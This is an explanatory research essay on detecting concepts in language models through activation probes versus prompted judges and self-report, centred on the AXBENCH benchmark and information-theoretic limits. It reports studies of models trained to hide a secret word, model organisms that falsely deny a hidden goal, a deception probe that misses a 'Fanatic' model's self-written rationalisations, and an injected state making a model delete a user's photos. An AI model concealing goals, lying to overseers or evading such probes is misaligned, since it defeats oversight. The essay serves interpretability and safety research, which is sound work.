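# Detecting concepts that language models cannot or will not report

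## Reading a concept from activations and asking a model about it

Concept detection is the task of deciding whether a given concept, such as fear or a false statement, is present in a text or in the internal state of a language model. This can be done by examining a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing the text, or by asking a language model directly. The choice matters most when a model represents something that never appears in its output, such as a fact that its training has taught it to conceal or a suspicion that the conversation is a test. Most comparisons of the two approaches use concepts that are easy to name, and it is unclear how far their results apply to concepts that a model cannot or will not report.

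A guessing game gives a simple example. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, took Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, and trained it further to give hints about a secret word, such as "gold". The word appears nowhere in the training conversations or the prompt. The model has to infer it from 300 sample games full of clues about alchemists and wedding rings. Another 150 examples taught it to refuse when someone demands the word outright. The finished model gives good hints for "gold" and, when a user asks what the word is, apologises and says it can't tell. (A sister model goes further. It answers health questions as if it knew the user's gender and, when asked, says that it cannot determine such things.)

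A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each token position it keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer reads and then updates. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a paper by researchers at Anthropic, compares the residual stream to a shared memory. At the first layer the residual stream encodes little more than which token is at that position, and by the last it holds what the model needs to predict the next token. An activation is this list of numbers at one layer and one token position.

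The secret word can be read from activations in the model's middle layers. Cywiński and colleagues took these activations while the model was refusing and used the logit lens to convert them into scores over the whole vocabulary. The logit lens treats an intermediate activation as if it were the final one. In an example they chose for its clarity, several forms of "gold" score high while the model outputs an apology. This method requires white-box access, meaning access to the model's weights and activations. With black-box access, an investigator can only choose the inputs and read the outputs.

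### Reading vectors, probes and AUROC

The logit lens returns whatever words happen to score high. Testing for one chosen concept usually starts from labelled examples: positives, where the concept is present, and negatives, where it is absent. The simplest detector subtracts one average from the other. In the version that Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, used for their benchmark of detection methods,

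w = (mean activation of the positives) − (mean activation of the negatives)

score(h) = h · w

Here h is a new activation and w is a reading vector, a direction in the space of activations. The dot product multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The further h extends along w, the higher the score.

A linear probe also scores an activation by a dot product, but it learns its weights by trial and error. It predicts a probability,

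p(h) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

and training adjusts w and the constant b to shrink the gap between these probabilities and the true labels.

Real activations have thousands of entries, but two are enough to show the difference between a reading vector and a probe. Suppose two positive texts give the activations (2, 5) and (2, −1), and two negative texts give (0, 3) and (0, −3). The means are (2, 2) and (0, 0), so the reading vector, which is their difference, is (2, 2). The positives then score 14 and 2 and the negatives score 6 and −6, so one negative scores higher than one positive. This happens because only the first entry tracks the concept. The second might track how formal the text is, and it affects the vector because these positives are more formal on average. A probe can learn to ignore the second entry: with w = (2, 0) and b = −2, it gives both positives a probability of 0.88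 and both negatives 0.12. On real data the probe may have no advantage, and the two methods did about equally well across the 500 concepts in AXBENCH.

AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual summary of how well a detector ranks examples. It is the chance that a random positive scores above a random negative, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The toy data contain four positive–negative pairs. The reading vector puts three of them in the right order, for an AUROC of 0.75, and the probe gets all four. (A real test would use texts that played no part in the training. It would also need a rule for combining the scores of many tokens, such as taking the highest or the average.)

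AUROC is convenient for comparing methods because it needs no threshold, but it can overstate how well a detector works in practice. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for falsification by AI agents reached an AUROC of 0.979. When its threshold was set to flag 2% of neutral turns, it caught 56.8% of the runs that contained falsification. At 1%, it caught 18.9%.

### Two things that go by the name of prompting

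A prompted judge is a language model that reads a text and answers a question about it. A self-report is a model's answer to a question about itself. Papers often call both "prompting", which causes a lot of confusion.

Whether prompting beats a white-box method can depend on which model is prompted. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained twenty models to give hints about a secret word, with a different word for each model. When asked directly for the word, the models never revealed it. A second model that was given the hints guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, and at least once in ten tries for 95% of the models. The logit lens, a white-box method, scored 16.5% and 35% on the same measures. AXBENCH's prompting baseline also uses a model as a judge.

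A judge can misread the evidence it is given. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) cites earlier work in which judges were swayed by the order of the answers, by length and style, by having written one of the answers themselves, and by a hypothesis planted in the prompt. In the paper's own experiment, a judge could inspect the system it was grading. It confirmed that a database migration had moved all 200 rows correctly, but a false note from a supposed expert still lowered its score from 0.99 to 0.70, turning a pass into a fail. In *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026), judges often changed their verdicts in response to superficial cues, such as where an answer came from, without acknowledging the cue.

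Better judges might fix all of those problems, but they can't make up for missing evidence. When the secret-word model refuses to answer, its reply contains no clue to the word. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built a clearer example with model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known trait. Two of these models deny having the same hidden goal, but only one of them has it, so only that one is lying. With the models' written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, and a judge has no evidence to tell them apart. A probe on the activations distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.995.

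Self-report does not have this problem, at least in principle, since the model that answers is the one whose state is in question. But it has problems of its own, one of which is that the question disturbs the state. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, had eight models rate how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were from 0 to 9, and read probes for the same states before and after the question. Compared with an ordinary next message, the question shifted the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations. A question about the length of the previous reply did too. Where ratings and probe scores were clearly linked, the probe accounted for about 2% of the variation in ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. The ratings seem to partly reflect a state that the question produced.

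A model's answer about itself can also be based only on the input text. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined experiments in which models learned to predict labels derived from their own activations. Simple classifiers that saw only the input did just as well. A self-report therefore needs what they call privileged access, meaning that it must depend on something in the model that can't be inferred from the input. Otherwise, the model is only judging the text, as an outside reader could.

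Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets similar conditions. The report must be accurate, it must change if the state changes, and the state must not influence it through text the model has already written. The model must also internally register the state as its own before describing it, though Lindsey concedes that the experiments do not show this directly. A model that calls itself a transformer can be accurate and still fail, because it learned the sentence in training. Lindsey added the activation pattern of a known concept to a model's activations and asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time under the best settings. *Latent Introspection* (2026) describes a stricter design, in which the transcript is identical with and without the added concept, so any success must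 come from the model's hidden states.

A model's probabilities sometimes reveal information missing from its replies. Hollinsworth and colleagues compared how likely each of eight model organisms was to admit or to deny having answered untruthfully. Among replies that all denied a hidden goal, this comparison alone separated false denials from true ones with a median AUROC of 0.913, compared with 0.908 for their probe.

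### A concept in the text and a state of the model

Readings from activations can also mislead. A model has to represent fear to follow a story about a frightened man, so a probe for fear will respond. That response is very little evidence about any state of the model itself.

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) tests how much of such a result comes from vocabulary alone, using static word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers for individual words that take no account of context. Averaged over a passage, these vectors reproduced much of the evidence that emotion concepts can be decoded from a language model, even for passages whose writers had to avoid naming the emotion. For example, a story about a man who has lost his job, whose wife has left him and who faces arrest can be linked to "desperate" without using the word, because its other words occur in similar contexts. A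 high AUROC on stories like these is therefore weak evidence about the model. Better evidence comes from scenarios that vary one quantity while keeping the wording nearly constant, and from experiments that change an activation and observe what the model then does.

A probe can also give different results when a model writes a text than when it reads one. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026), a deception probe flagged none of the rationalisations that one model, nicknamed the Fanatic, wrote for itself, but it fired every time the model read rationalisations with the same meaning that someone else had written. The probe may miss this model's way of deceiving. It's also possible that the model has no deceptive state when it writes, and that the probe reacts to deceptive-looking text when the model reads. The scores alone don't show which explanation is correct.

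Models can also retain access to their input text when a concept is injected into their activations. Lindsey injected a concept over the tokens of an unrelated sentence and found that models could copy out the sentence and name the concept, both well above chance.

### Four cases

For a given concept at a given moment, a model can be in one of four situations:

1. **Absent.** The model does not represent the concept.
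2. **Reported.** The model represents the concept and says so when asked.
3. **Out of reach.** The model represents the concept, but its verbal report has no access to it.
4. **Withheld.** The model represents the concept and could report it, but does not.

A concept that a model has learned can be absent from its activations, which is easy to overlook. The secret-word model can refuse a question without retrieving the word, and Cywiński and colleagues found the word in the activations during only a fraction of refusals. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained one model to promote a fictional cloud provider to business customers, and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe flagged 94% of its denials to business customers and 2% of its denials to free users. They suggest that the model may not "believe" it has the goal when it is in its free-tier role, in which case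 the probe was correct to leave nearly all of those denials unflagged.

The case where a model reports the concept in its activations is the best understood. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. Just before the answer, the component for "soccer" stood out in the activations, and the model said soccer. When the researchers replaced that component with the one for "rugby", the model said rugby, which shows that its report drew on the representation.

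*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026) describes a state that models may be unable to report. Ferrara added a direction associated with pain to the activations of open models and asked them what had changed. A probe could tell the injected pain from injected sadness with 98% to 100% accuracy. The pain also affected behaviour. When Qwen2.5-32B had to choose between deleting a user's photographs and switching on a desk lamp, it deleted the photographs in 80% to 83% of trials under pain, against 16% to 29% under sadness. Yet in 2,880 trials it never named the pain. Reluctance may explain this, since chat models learn to deny having feelings, but removing that trained denial did not produce the missing reports. A small trained add-on did enable the 7B and 8B models to report the state on every held-out task. "Cannot" here therefore means "cannot as currently trained", which is less distinct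 from withholding than it may seem.

The secret word counts as "withheld", at least while the model is giving hints, because there is evidence that the model could say it. When researchers played a few rounds and then wrote the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret word is", the model finished the sentence correctly 57.5% of the time.

A model may also leave a concept unmentioned because nobody asked about it, so the omission alone doesn't show that the model cannot or will not report it. For example, Claude can continue a passage and break its lines at about the right width, which requires some estimate of line length. While it does this, number words don't appear among the representations that Anthropic's researchers identify as ready to be put into words. When Claude is asked how long the line is, numbers appear there and it answers "46". Replacing the representations of numbers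 in the forties with those of numbers in the sixties changes the answer to "65" but doesn't move the line breaks.

Most direct comparisons between reading activations and prompting use concepts that models do report, which are plain enough in the text for a judge to name and a researcher to label. It is unclear whether the results, whichever method does better, apply to concepts that a model cannot or will not report.

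## How labelled concept datasets select for concepts that can be named

A dataset for concept detection has to start from a written list of concepts, which leaves out any concept that nobody has words for. Later steps leave out more. AXBENCH is a good example because it tests reading vectors, probes and a prompted judge on the same concepts, and several studies from 2026 reuse its concepts or its judge.

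### Where the concepts come from

Wu and colleagues took their concepts from the labels of sparse autoencoder features. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a much longer list of numbers, called features, while keeping almost all of them at zero for any given token. Many features each respond to one recognisable thing, such as Arabic text or citations in scientific papers, but the autoencoder does not label them.

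A second language model writes the names. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) describe the basic method in *Position*, which is to show the model some texts where a feature is high and some where it is low, and ask what the high ones have in common. Neuronpedia, a website about the internals of neural networks, publishes labels of this kind for the Gemma models. GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini wrote most of the labels in AXBENCH. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 labels for each of the four layers where they read activations, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. Examples are "biographical information about a person", "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

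A concept that the model represents may still be missing from this list, because the autoencoder may have no feature for it. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, looked for a refusal feature in autoencoders trained on a small Qwen chat model's activations on web text. They found no clean one, though refusing is a large part of what a chat model learns to do. Rumbelow (2026), in *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*, points out that the autoencoders behind AXBENCH's labels were also trained on text like Gemma's pretraining data. The list may therefore lack concepts that matter mainly when a model is talking to a user.

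A feature can also get the wrong name. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found a feature that identifies places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". If AXBENCH had sampled that label, it would have produced texts about researchers instead of places in Italy.

Mismatches like this may be common. AXBENCH tests the feature each label came from as a detector for that label's concept, and these features averaged an AUROC of only 0.695. When Wu and colleagues instead picked whichever feature best separated the training texts, the average rose to 0.917. They attribute part of the low score to the labels, which they say are often biased towards individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

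### Texts written on request

From here on, AXBENCH uses only the label. For the label "terms related to root in mathematical contexts", GPT-4o mini first assigns the concept to one of three genres (text, code or maths) and then receives a maths problem. One problem in the pool is about John, who saves $25 a month for two years and then spends $400 repairing his car. GPT-4o mini has to answer the problem while including elements related to the concept, preferably without copying words from the label, even if the result doesn't fully make sense. A positive text might solve the problem and mention that 20 is the square root of 400.

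Most of the negatives are Gemma's ordinary answers to unrelated instructions. For a few harder ones, GPT-4o mini lists words close to the concept, looks for one with an unrelated second meaning, and writes an answer that uses the word in that other meaning. Here it might write about the roots of an oak tree, which a detector that merely responds to the word "root" would wrongly flag. Hard negatives appear only in the test data. Each concept has 36 positives, 36 ordinary negatives and, on average, about four hard ones.

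Generating examples by instruction loses any concept that the generator can't express in writing when told to. AXBENCH counts a text as positive because GPT-4o mini was told to include the concept, so the method depends on the instruction producing an instance of that concept. This works for square roots, since a text that mentions a square root contains one, but much less well for boredom, since someone can write about boredom on request without being bored.

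A smaller problem is that GPT-4o mini is prompted to return no hard negatives for concepts that are too broad, too vague or specific technical terms, so those concepts are paired only with easy negatives.

### Scoring and results

Gemma processes each test text, and the white-box methods score its activations. The prompted judge, again GPT-4o mini, is given only the label and the text, not Gemma's activations or the training examples. It writes a short explanation and rates the concept as absent (0), minimally or awkwardly present (1) or clearly present (2). AXBENCH does not test self-report, because Gemma is never asked about itself.

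If the judge can't see a concept in the text, the concept stays in the detection data and only lowers the judge's score. The other half of AXBENCH, which tests steering, requires the concept to show in the model's output. Steering means pushing that output towards a concept, either with an instruction or by adding a vector to the model's activations. GPT-4o mini grades each output for the concept, for relevance to the user's request and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. A vector that changed Gemma's internal state but not its writing would therefore score zero.

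The judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which uses AXBENCH's judge, reports the original check, in which five people rated 30 steered outputs each. Their ratings correlated at 0.57 with one another and 0.58 with the judge's. But the people were also reading text, so this check doesn't test whether the people or the judge would notice something that the text doesn't show.

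These are the averages over the four settings:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-means reading vector | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| ReFT-r1 (one learned direction for both tasks) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Bag of words (a classifier that counts words) | 0.914 | not applicable |
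| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |

Prompting was by far the best method for steering and scored slightly below the best method for detection. Wu and colleagues found no significant difference between the top three detectors. In one of the four settings, the later layer of the 9B model, the judge had the highest score, at 0.943.

The gap was much wider when positives were rare. Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives, so that only about 1% of the texts contained the concept. They measured F1, which falls when a detector misses positives or raises false alarms. The reading vector scored between 0.71 and 0.79 and the judge between 0.44 and 0.50. The judge's three-value scale probably lowers its score here, because it leaves very little choice of threshold.

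### Trying "the model believes it is being tested"

This concept has a perfectly good name, and it would still go wrong at every step.

Suppose an autoencoder had a feature for this belief. The labelling model would be given the texts on which the feature was high, probably exam questions and benchmark problems. The natural label would be something like "exam-style questions", which describes the texts but leaves out the belief.

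Someone could add the right label by hand, since AXBENCH accepts any list of descriptions. GPT-4o mini would then have to answer an instruction and include elements related to the belief. Asked why some people choose private schools, it might describe the benefits of small classes and add that this looks like a test of its knowledge. But it would write this because the prompt called for it, and Gemma, whose activations are the ones that matter, would only be reading the result, so neither model needs to believe that anyone is testing it.

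The negatives are worse. About 15% of the ordinary ones are answers to maths problems that Wu and colleagues took from GSM8K, a standard benchmark for language models. If Gemma ever represents that it is being tested, it could well do so while answering these problems, and the dataset would count the answers as negatives. The hard negatives would use a word like "test" in another sense, perhaps a blood test or a cricket match. That helps to separate the concept from the word, but the difficulty is in separating the model's belief that it is being tested from talk about being tested.

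The results would not show any of this. The judge would detect the remarks about testing, the reading vector would point towards texts that contain such remarks, and both could easily score above 0.9 while detecting a different concept from the intended one.

An alternative to using generated text is to compare a model's activations on benchmark questions with those on ordinary chat. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) warns that probes trained on this comparison may respond to the layout of the prompt. However, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) cites work that recovered a real signal by varying layout and context separately.

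### Datasets that people had already labelled

Datasets can select for nameable concepts even without any generated text. Kantamneni and colleagues gathered 113 existing yes-or-no classification tasks, ran each text through Gemma 2 9B and trained probes on the activation at the last token. People had written the labels long before the study, so all of the concepts have names. The concepts differ a lot in where the evidence for them is.

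Many labels are facts that a careful reader can determine from the text alone. Twenty-one of the datasets are named after two-word phrases, such as "living room" or "blood pressure", and the task is to say whether the phrase occurs in the sentence. Other datasets involve deciding whether a message is spam, a sentence is grammatical, one statement follows from another, or a piece of code is in C, Python or HTML.

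Judging by their titles, about 30 datasets test for a fact about a named person, place or work. In one of them, the whole input is an athlete's name. "Jimmy Butler" is a positive for basketball and "Steve Balboni" is a negative. The names don't indicate the sport, so the probe can recover the labels only if the model has information about the athletes. A prompted judge with that information can answer just as well. The same applies to questions about whether a science answer is correct.

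Some labels describe where a text came from, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a person or a language model wrote a passage. Others describe the author, such as whether someone tweeting about a new apartment was happy. In these cases the text contains clues but may not be enough to determine the label. None of the 113 labels describes the state of Gemma itself.

The study also doesn't show whether prompting beats reading activations, because none of its detectors is a prompted judge. It tested whether probes on autoencoder features improve on other probes, and all five baseline methods read activations too. When the researchers added autoencoder probes to the methods from which they chose the best for each task, they chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly. Peng and colleagues cite this paper and AXBENCH together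 as evidence that autoencoders perform worse than simple baselines such as logistic regression and prompting, but the evidence about prompting comes only from AXBENCH.

### What "biased towards prompting" could mean

The claim that all of these datasets are biased towards prompting could mean three different things, and a dataset can have one of these problems without the others.

Labels that come from a prompted model may favour a prompted judge. In AXBENCH, GPT-4o mini wrote many of the concept labels, wrote all of the positive texts and then acted as the judge. If it applies an unusual standard for what counts as "statements about the nature and condition of entities" (a real AXBENCH concept), it will apply the same standard when judging. Most of the labels that Kantamneni and colleagues use don't have this problem, but a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences is an exception.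 They suspected errors in it, so they had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences. The vote disagreed with 25% of the original labels, whereas an earlier check with native speakers had disagreed with 13%. A prompted judge would have a clear advantage on the corrected labels because prompted models produced them. Getting the labels from another source would solve this problem.

Another complaint is that every concept in the benchmark has a ready name. You can't ask a judge about a concept you can't describe, but a reading vector needs only examples. A benchmark made entirely of named concepts therefore leaves out the cases where prompting can't be used.

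A white-box method can also detect the concepts in AXBENCH nearly as well from written descriptions as from labelled texts. Wu and colleagues trained a model to turn a description directly into a ReFT-r1 direction and tested it on concepts it had never seen. These directions reached AUROCs of 0.945 and 0.965 in the two settings tested, compared with 0.965 and 0.966 for directions learned from labelled texts.

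Models can also fail to report concepts that have names. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes an experiment that injected 500 concepts, all with ordinary names, into the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model detected 55 of them at least 90% of the time and 63 of them never. The ones it never detected included abstract words such as "irony" and "karma", but also "pillows", "silk" and "mirrors". These results are for one layer and one injection strength, so the model might detect some of the 63 under other settings. A benchmark that selects for named concepts therefore doesn't select exactly for what a model can report about itself.

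The last complaint, and I think the most serious for concealed concepts, would be that the evidence is in the text.

A judge then has all the information it needs, and reading activations can at best match a perfect reader of the text. Whether a concept is in the text is separate from whether it has a name. Peng and colleagues describe a language model writing a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". As soon as that line was finished, a feature for "rabbit" was active, and the second line went on to end in "rabbit". The concept has a common name, but it was not yet in the text when the first line ended.

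The couplet is also an exception to Peng and colleagues' own argument that once autoencoders have helped someone find and name a concept, a language model can label texts for it directly, without the activations. Labelling the couplet's first line for "rabbit" would find nothing. The argument does hold for their other main example, finding what makes people click on headlines, because a headline either mentions a protest or doesn't.

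The three properties combine differently in the cases so far:

| Case | Label from a prompted model | Ready name | Evidence in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical roots, in AXBENCH | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Living room" occurs in a sentence | No | Yes | Yes |
| Jimmy Butler plays basketball | No | Yes | No, but a judge may know it |
| The secret word "gold", during a refusal | No | Yes | No |

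### What the results do to the claim

Selecting nameable concepts was not enough to make prompting the best method in AXBENCH's detection test. The prompted judge came slightly behind three methods that read activations, even though it had a name for every concept and evidence in the text, and the same model had written the positive examples.

This doesn't show that the activations held something the text lacked. The reading vector and the probe learned from 144 labelled texts per concept, while the judge had only a label, and some of the labels are vague. Those texts show what GPT-4o mini writes when given a label, which is what the test measures. A bag-of-words model trained on the same examples reached 0.914 without using activations, and at the later layer of the 2B model it beat the judge by 0.931 to 0.921. The judge's coarse scale also lowers its score, because a positive and a negative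 with the same rating count as only half a correct ordering. A judge with a finer scale and a few examples might close the gap, which was only 0.013 on average.

The claim of bias fits the steering results better. The steering task is to include a named concept in a response, and Peng and colleagues point out that chat models learn to follow this kind of instruction. Even so, a method called HyperSteer scores slightly higher than prompting on Wu and colleagues' later leaderboard, with 0.742 and 1.091 in the two reported settings, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting.

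AXBENCH compares the methods only where a reader of the text could in principle do well. Calling it "biased towards prompting" is too strong if that means prompting is bound to win. The reading vector's narrow win and the judge's good score on AXBENCH are equally poor evidence that these methods would find a hidden goal.

### Later studies with the same concepts

Work from 2026 mostly still selects for concepts that can be named. Rumbelow sorted Gemma's activations into regions without labels, then used AXBENCH's training texts to choose the best region for each of the 500 concepts. The chosen regions averaged 0.937 on the later layer of the 2B model, which is higher than the judge's 0.921 but only 0.006 above the bag of words.

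*Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) tested HARP on ten AXBENCH concepts. HARP is a language model agent with a searchable database of activations and tools for doing arithmetic on them. To detect a named concept, the agent writes 25 sentences in closely matched pairs, with and without the concept, and builds a reading vector from Gemma's activations on them. First GPT-4o mini and then the agent must therefore be able to express the concept on request.

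They compared HARP with an autoencoder feature and with an activation oracle, a language model that has learned to answer questions about activations. The question put to the oracle was whether "this text" involves the concept, so even here the target is a property of the text. There was no prompted judge reading the text itself. The study does, however, report hard negatives separately:

| Method | All negatives (AUROC) | Hard negatives only (AUROC) |
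|---|---|---|
| HARP | 0.892 | 0.856 |
| Activation oracle | 0.877 | 0.756 |
| Autoencoder feature | 0.704 | 0.693 |

The oracle drops by 0.121 and HARP by 0.036, which Balasubramanian and Feizi take as a sign that the oracle relies partly on surface cues. That seems plausible, but there are only 48 hard negatives across all ten concepts. They also have little effect on the headline AUROC, because ordinary negatives outnumber them by more than seven to one.

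*MAxBench* (2026) moves further towards concepts with names, since each of its concepts is close to being a list of words. The concepts are categories such as animals, countries, vehicles and days of the week, and a language model scores the variety of a steered output by listing the category members that the output mentions.

Rumbelow, and separately Balasubramanian and Feizi, also tested whether their methods could find information that a model conceals. AXBENCH's concepts were unsuitable for this, so both studies used models that had learned to hide a secret word.

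## When activations carry information that text does not

People usually make the case for reading activations informally: a model knows more than it writes, so it pays to look inside. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A model's activations sometimes hold information about a concept that its text does not.
2. Someone with realistic tools can extract that information.
3. Cheaper methods, such as asking a better question, would not have found it.

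If all three hold, reading activations will detect some concepts that text-based methods miss.

The third premise is easy to forget. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "elicitation confounder" for the error of crediting a white-box tool with a finding that prompting alone would have produced. Suppose an investigator applies the logit lens to the secret-word model, sees "gold" and credits the lens. Writing the opening of the reply for the model also produced the word more than half the time, so this result is weak evidence that the activations were needed. A fair test compares the investigator with a second one who gets the same number of questions but no white-box tool.

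### A limit on the gain

Zhong and colleagues prove a limit on how much a white-box tool can add. An evaluator has to predict a yes-or-no fact Y about an input X. In their benchmark, where models learn a hidden decision rule, Y is the model's answer to X. The proof only needs Y to have two values, so Y could equally be whether a concept is present. The evaluator already has D, a transcript of earlier questions and answers, and V, the model's explanation of itself. W is the output of the white-box tool. If Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor, which always sees X as well, then

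0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X))

The last term, I(Y; W | D, V, X), is conditional mutual information. It measures how much learning W reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, for someone who already knows D, V and X. The unit here is the nat, and learning the result of a fair coin flip removes about 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

The lower limit is zero because a predictor need not use W. For the upper limit, let p be the probability of "yes" given D, V and X, and q the probability given D, V, X and W.

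1. The best predictor picks the likelier answer, so it is right with probability ½ + |p − ½| without W and ½ + |q − ½| with it.
2. The gain is the average of |q − ½| − |p − ½|, which can't exceed the average of |q − p|.
3. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, gives |q − p| ≤ √(½ · KL). KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure in nats of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones.
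4. An average of square roots is never more than the square root of the average, and the average KL is exactly I(Y; W | D, V, X).

When the text determines a label, activations cannot add information about it. For example, reading a sentence is enough to tell whether it contains "living room", so the conditional mutual information between the activations and that label, given the text, is zero.

If W carries 0.02 nats, the limit is √0.01, or 10 percentage points. This is nearly achievable. Suppose the evaluator's probability is 50% given the text alone, and the activations raise it to 60% half the time and lower it to 40% the other half. W then carries 0.0201 nats, and accuracy rises from 50% to 60%.

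In other cases the limit is far higher than the actual gain in accuracy. Suppose an evaluator who has read the text gives "yes" a probability of 90%, and the activations change that to 99% or 81%, equally often. The best guess is "yes" either way, so accuracy doesn't change, although W carries 0.054 nats of information and the formula gives a limit of 16 points. The activation reading is still useful for deciding which texts to check by hand. Ranking these texts by it gives an AUROC of 0.75, compared with 0.5 without it.

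A bigger problem is that Acc* assumes the best possible predictor, which nobody has. A real evaluator can gain more than the formula allows, because they may learn something from W that they could have worked out from D, V and X but didn't.

### Text and weights determine the activations

A model computes its activations from only its weights and the text. (Models often choose their next token at random, but the chosen token then becomes part of the text.) Someone with the weights, the text and unlimited time could therefore work out every activation. For that person, the activations add no information about any concept, including hidden goals, so the conditional mutual information is zero.

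In *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) proved that the activations of BERT, an earlier language model, can't contain more information about a label, such as a word's part of speech, than the sentence itself. The proof relies on the data-processing inequality, the rule that computing on data can't add information to it. They concluded that probing for linguistic properties may not be well-founded.

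The activations also determine the text. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved that in a standard transformer with randomly initialised weights, two different prompts have zero probability of producing the same final activation at the last token. Training doesn't change this. They found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. Their algorithm recovers the exact prompt from the activations at one layer by trying tokens at each position in order until the activation matches.

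So premise 1 is false for an observer who knows the weights and has unlimited computing power. Real observers fall short of this in two ways, and activations can help with both.

People reading a model's transcripts may not know its weights, or at least not what the weights do. The two models from Hollinsworth and colleagues deny the same hidden goal, but their activations provide information that the transcripts lack because activations depend on what each model learned in training.

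The observer may also be unable to do the computation. Someone who has a model's several billion weights can't tell by inspecting them what the model will represent when it reads a given sentence. Running the model does the computation for them.

### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines information in a way that accounts for the observer's computational limits. It gives the example of an intercepted coded message about an enemy's plans. Under the usual mathematical definition, the coded message contains as much information about the plans as the plain text does, because unlimited computation could decrypt it, but it is useless to someone with limited computing power and no key.

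To measure this, choose a family F of predictors that the observer is able to use, such as all linear probes. Then

H_F(Y | X) = the lowest average of −ln f(Y | X) that any f in F can achieve

I_F(X → Y) = H_F(Y) − H_F(Y | X)

H_F(Y) is the uncertainty about Y that remains for the best predictor in F without X, and H_F(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains for the best predictor given X. The usable information in X about Y is the first minus the second. If F contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller F, computation can create usable information, as decrypting the message does. Computation inside a network can also reduce it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a representation can encode a label so nonlinearly that it has high total information but low usable information.

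Language models create usable information as they process a text. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) gave Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, a list of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed. A linear probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of at most 0.60 through layer 4 and about 0.95 by layer 16. A simple measure of word overlap between premises and conclusion reached 0.759. The premises determined the answer from the start, but the probe could read it reliably only after the middle layers had computed it.

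A more capable judge could close this kind of gap by doing the logic itself. It would do no better on the two models that deny the same goal, because their text doesn't contain the answer in any form.

Usable information also suggests a better way to compare methods. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline and another on the baseline and the activations together:

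gain = performance(baseline + activations) − performance(baseline)

Testing activations and text separately can be misleading. If activations encoded a word's part of speech only where the word alone left it ambiguous, they would predict part of speech less accurately than the words alone, even though everything they encoded would be new information. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder case in RoBERTa, a model related to BERT. Separate tests suggested that information about parts of speech fades in the later layers. Using conditional probing, they found that the information from context remains and only what was already available from the word fades.

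For concept detection, the baseline could be a judge's score. AXBENCH tests its judge and its reading vectors separately, so the 0.013 gap between their scores does not measure how much either would add to the other. Even if the judge had scored higher, the activations might have revealed cases that it missed.

### Answering without the activations

Some tests of white-box tools do not require access to the activations. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tests two methods that use verbalizers. Like the activation oracle, verbalizers are language models that answer questions about a model's activations. Patchscopes inserts a single activation into the verbalizer and needs no training when the verbalizer is the same model as the one being studied. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations from every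 token position and trains the verbalizer to answer questions about them.

The tasks came from earlier papers on these methods. The target model reads a text that mentions, say, the United States, and the verbalizer has to name the currency. As a control, Li and colleagues gave an ordinary copy of the model the text and the question, with no activations. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens. These are the accuracies for Llama 3.1 8B:

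| Task | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
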